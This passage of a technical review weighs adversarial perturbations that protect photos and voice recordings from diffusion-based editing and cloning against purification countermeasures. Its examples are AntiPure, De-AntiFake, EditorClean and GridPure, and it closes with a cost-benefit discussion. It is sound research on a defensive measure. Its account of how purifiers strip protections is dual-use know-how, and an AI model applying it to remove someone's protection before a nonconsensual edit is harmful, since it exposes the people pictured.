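Pleimling and colleagues tried to include a purifier in the optimisation, with little success. They cleaned the picture after each step of UnGANable's search and continued from the cleaned version. On 17 photos, the new perturbations resisted cleaning only 17% of the time, and the loss soon stopped rising. As they describe it, the search did not use gradients through the purifier, so each cleaning may have undone the previous step. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that no resistant perturbation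 exists.

Attackers who optimise against a purification defence can still fool the classifier it protects, so purification does not remove every small perturbation, but changing a classifier's label is easier than controlling an edit.

### Attacking the purifier itself

AntiPure, by Yang and colleagues, tries to make the purifier damage the picture instead of trying to get a perturbation through it intact. The operator then fine-tunes on damaged pictures, even if the fine-tuning itself works normally. At each PGD step, AntiPure picks one of the purifier's time steps and uses the denoiser's prediction there, so it does not have to run the whole purifier.

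The loss has three parts. The first raises the purifier's ordinary denoising error, and the second strengthens fine patterns in its estimate of the clean picture. The third makes the denoiser give similar predictions for two different time steps, $t$ and $t'$, by minimising

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|_2^2.$$

The denoiser should respond differently to light and heavy noise. Blurring this distinction makes it more likely to remove the wrong amount.

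Attacking a purifier is harder than attacking a latent diffusion model. The purifier here works directly on pixels, so it has no image encoder to attack. Its weights never change, so the perturbation cannot corrupt its training. It adds only a limited amount of noise, which leaves the overall layout in place. Yang and colleagues conclude that the protector can change mostly fine texture, and they present AntiPure as a diagnostic test of purification, not a complete protection.

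After purification and DreamBooth fine-tuning on celebrity portraits, AntiPure had the lowest identity match of five methods, at 0.611. The other four, including Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, scored between 0.642 and 0.673. Fine-tuning on untreated portraits gave 0.694. The purifier alone may cause some of the drop from 0.694, but probably no more than 0.02, since one of the purified sets still reached 0.673. The remaining effect is small, and a detector still found a face in about 90% of the generated images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure may not hide the person's identity, and aim instead for visible flaws that let people recognise the picture as fake.

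Purifying longer helped against Anti-DreamBooth but not against AntiPure. Between the lightest and heaviest purification, the identity match rose from 0.602 to 0.639 for Anti-DreamBooth and fell from 0.636 to 0.599 for AntiPure. An operator facing AntiPure would therefore do better to purify less or use another purifier. AntiPure assumes full access to the purifier, and Yang and colleagues leave better transfer to unknown purifiers for future work.

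AntiPure relies on fine patterns because the purifier controls them least, while BlurGuard smooths such patterns away. A protector who doesn't know which countermeasure to expect would have to split one perturbation budget between fine and coarse patterns.

### The same pattern in speech

A voice-cloning system imitates a speaker from a recording, and protectors can perturb the recording before releasing it. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested these perturbations against purification. Existing purifiers removed a considerable part of the protection but left distortions in the internal features that cloning systems use, so the clones were still worse than normal.

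Fan and colleagues then added a second stage, which adjusts the purified recording using its phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language, to bring it closer to natural speech. This got past the protections better than earlier purifiers did. The remaining protection had apparently come partly from damage done by those purifiers, so it disappeared when a better one repaired the damage. The comparison of GridPure and EditorClean shows a similar effect in images. A protection may therefore survive today's purifiers partly because they damage the input.

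### Is it worthwhile to raise the operator's cost?

Salman and colleagues presented their perturbations as a way of making editing harder. By that standard, an unreliable protection can still be useful if it makes enough operators give up. How much harder it makes editing depends on the easiest countermeasure that gives the operator what they want. Ordinary compression may be enough against DiffusionGuard, while AdvDM requires something stronger.

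Stronger countermeasures also need little computing time per picture. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, EditorClean took about a minute per picture on one consumer graphics card, compared with three minutes for GridPure and 12 for IMPRESS. Someone who wants to edit one portrait will hardly notice a minute, and can reuse the cleaned copy for any number of edits. Cleaning a million scraped photos at that speed would take the same card almost two years, so the processing time matters more to bulk collectors, although a company could spread the work over many cards or change its training instead.

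General-purpose image models also reduce the skill needed to remove the protection. Someone who can ask such a model to put a person in a different scene can ask it to clean the photo first. The benefit of imperfect protection depends mainly on what share of would-be operators stop after a bad result instead of trying again, which none of these studies measured.

Protection also has drawbacks for the owner. Perturbations can visibly degrade a picture, and Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept private. Suppose protection makes 30% of operators give up, and every picture carries the same risk. An owner who posts the same pictures as before reduces the expected misuse by 30%. If the owner feels safer and posts 50% more, the expected misuse rises to $1.5 \times 0.7 = 1.05$ times its original, unprotected level.

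A free tool with an acceptable visible effect is probably worth using on a picture that the owner would publish anyway, since it may stop the least persistent operators. Its protection is a poor reason to publish an intimate photo or an artist's unreleased work, because a single successful copy can do most of the harm. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining perturbations with records of a picture's origin and enforcement by platforms. A platform can remove an abusive edit even after the operator has erased the perturbation.
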